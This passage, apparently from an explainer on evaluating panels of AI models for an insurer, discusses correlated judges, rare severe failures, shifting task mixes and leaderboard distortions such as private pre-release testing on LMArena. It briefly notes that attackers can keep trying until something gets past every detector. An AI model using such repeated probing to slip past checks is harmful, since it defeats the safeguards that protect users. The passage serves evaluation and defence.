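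Detectors can also miss the same cases. *JuryProbe* (2026) studies panels of judges that check factual claims without looking anything up. When these judges miss the same false claims, their agreement is misleading, so *JuryProbe* checks risky acceptances against sources. The 32 judges of toxic comments in the study by Li and colleagues were equivalent to only about 1.7 independent votes. Attackers can also keep trying until something gets past every detector, so coverage of past attacks may overstate the protection against future ones.

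The same approach could choose a few tests to run before each release of a model. Each candidate would be a test, each task would be a model with a known flaw, and a yes would mean that the test reveals that model's flaw. The weakness is that the sample can't include flaws nobody has discovered.

### What the judgments can miss

All these uses depend on people judging the right qualities. An insurer that compares forty candidates by its managers' preferences selects for whatever the managers like, which may include a confident tone or a promise that the policy doesn't support. Asking more managers won't help if most of them share these preferences. It is safer to check the facts with a yes/no question first and compare only the drafts that pass.

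Averages also hide rare but severe failures. A failure on one claim in 1,000 lowers coverage by only a tenth of a percentage point, even if it costs more than all the other failures combined. A random sample of 738 claims, enough to estimate coverage to within five points, has a 48% chance of containing no such failure. The insurer should therefore examine its highest-stakes claims separately, in larger numbers than a random sample would include.

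The mix of tasks can change after an insurer chooses a committee. Suppose the committee covers 90% of storm claims and 50% of theft claims. Its coverage is 82% in winter, if storm claims make up 80% of the work, and 58% in summer, if they make up 20%. An insurer that has stored its judgments by type of claim can calculate these figures without asking anyone again, and can choose a different committee for the new mix. It can't do this for a type of claim that the sample never contained, but it can still say that coverage falls by at most as many percentage points as the share of work that has changed.

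New models also make a choice out of date, but to decide whether to add one, the insurer needs to test it only on claims the committee misses. If the committee misses 30% of claims, judging the new model on 185 missed claims estimates its rescue rate to within 10 points, and so its marginal gain to within three points. Replacing a member takes more work, because the insurer must also test the new model on the claims that only the model being replaced solves. If a supplier changes a model without changing its name, the stored judgments apply only to the old version.

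### Public votes as a cheap substitute

Public comparison sites such as LMArena offer many free judgments, but their users' prompts differ from the insurer's claims. Haghtalab and colleagues also showed that pooling votes can hide the preferences of a large minority.

The way a site runs its comparisons can also distort the ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that LMArena let some large developers test many unreleased versions privately and publish only the best result. It counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4. It also found that the site showed proprietary models more often than open ones, which gave proprietary developers more data on what voters like. LMArena replied that its testing policy was public and open to all developers, and disputed some of the figures, including the share of open models.

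Private testing can raise a score through luck alone. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good versions, and each measured rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. Ranking the released model only on votes cast after release removes this error. The developer still keeps the real advantage of having picked the version that the site's voters like best, but that advantage may not help a claimant at all.

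Public rankings are more useful for deciding which forty candidates to consider than for choosing three of them, since a ranking doesn't show complementarity.
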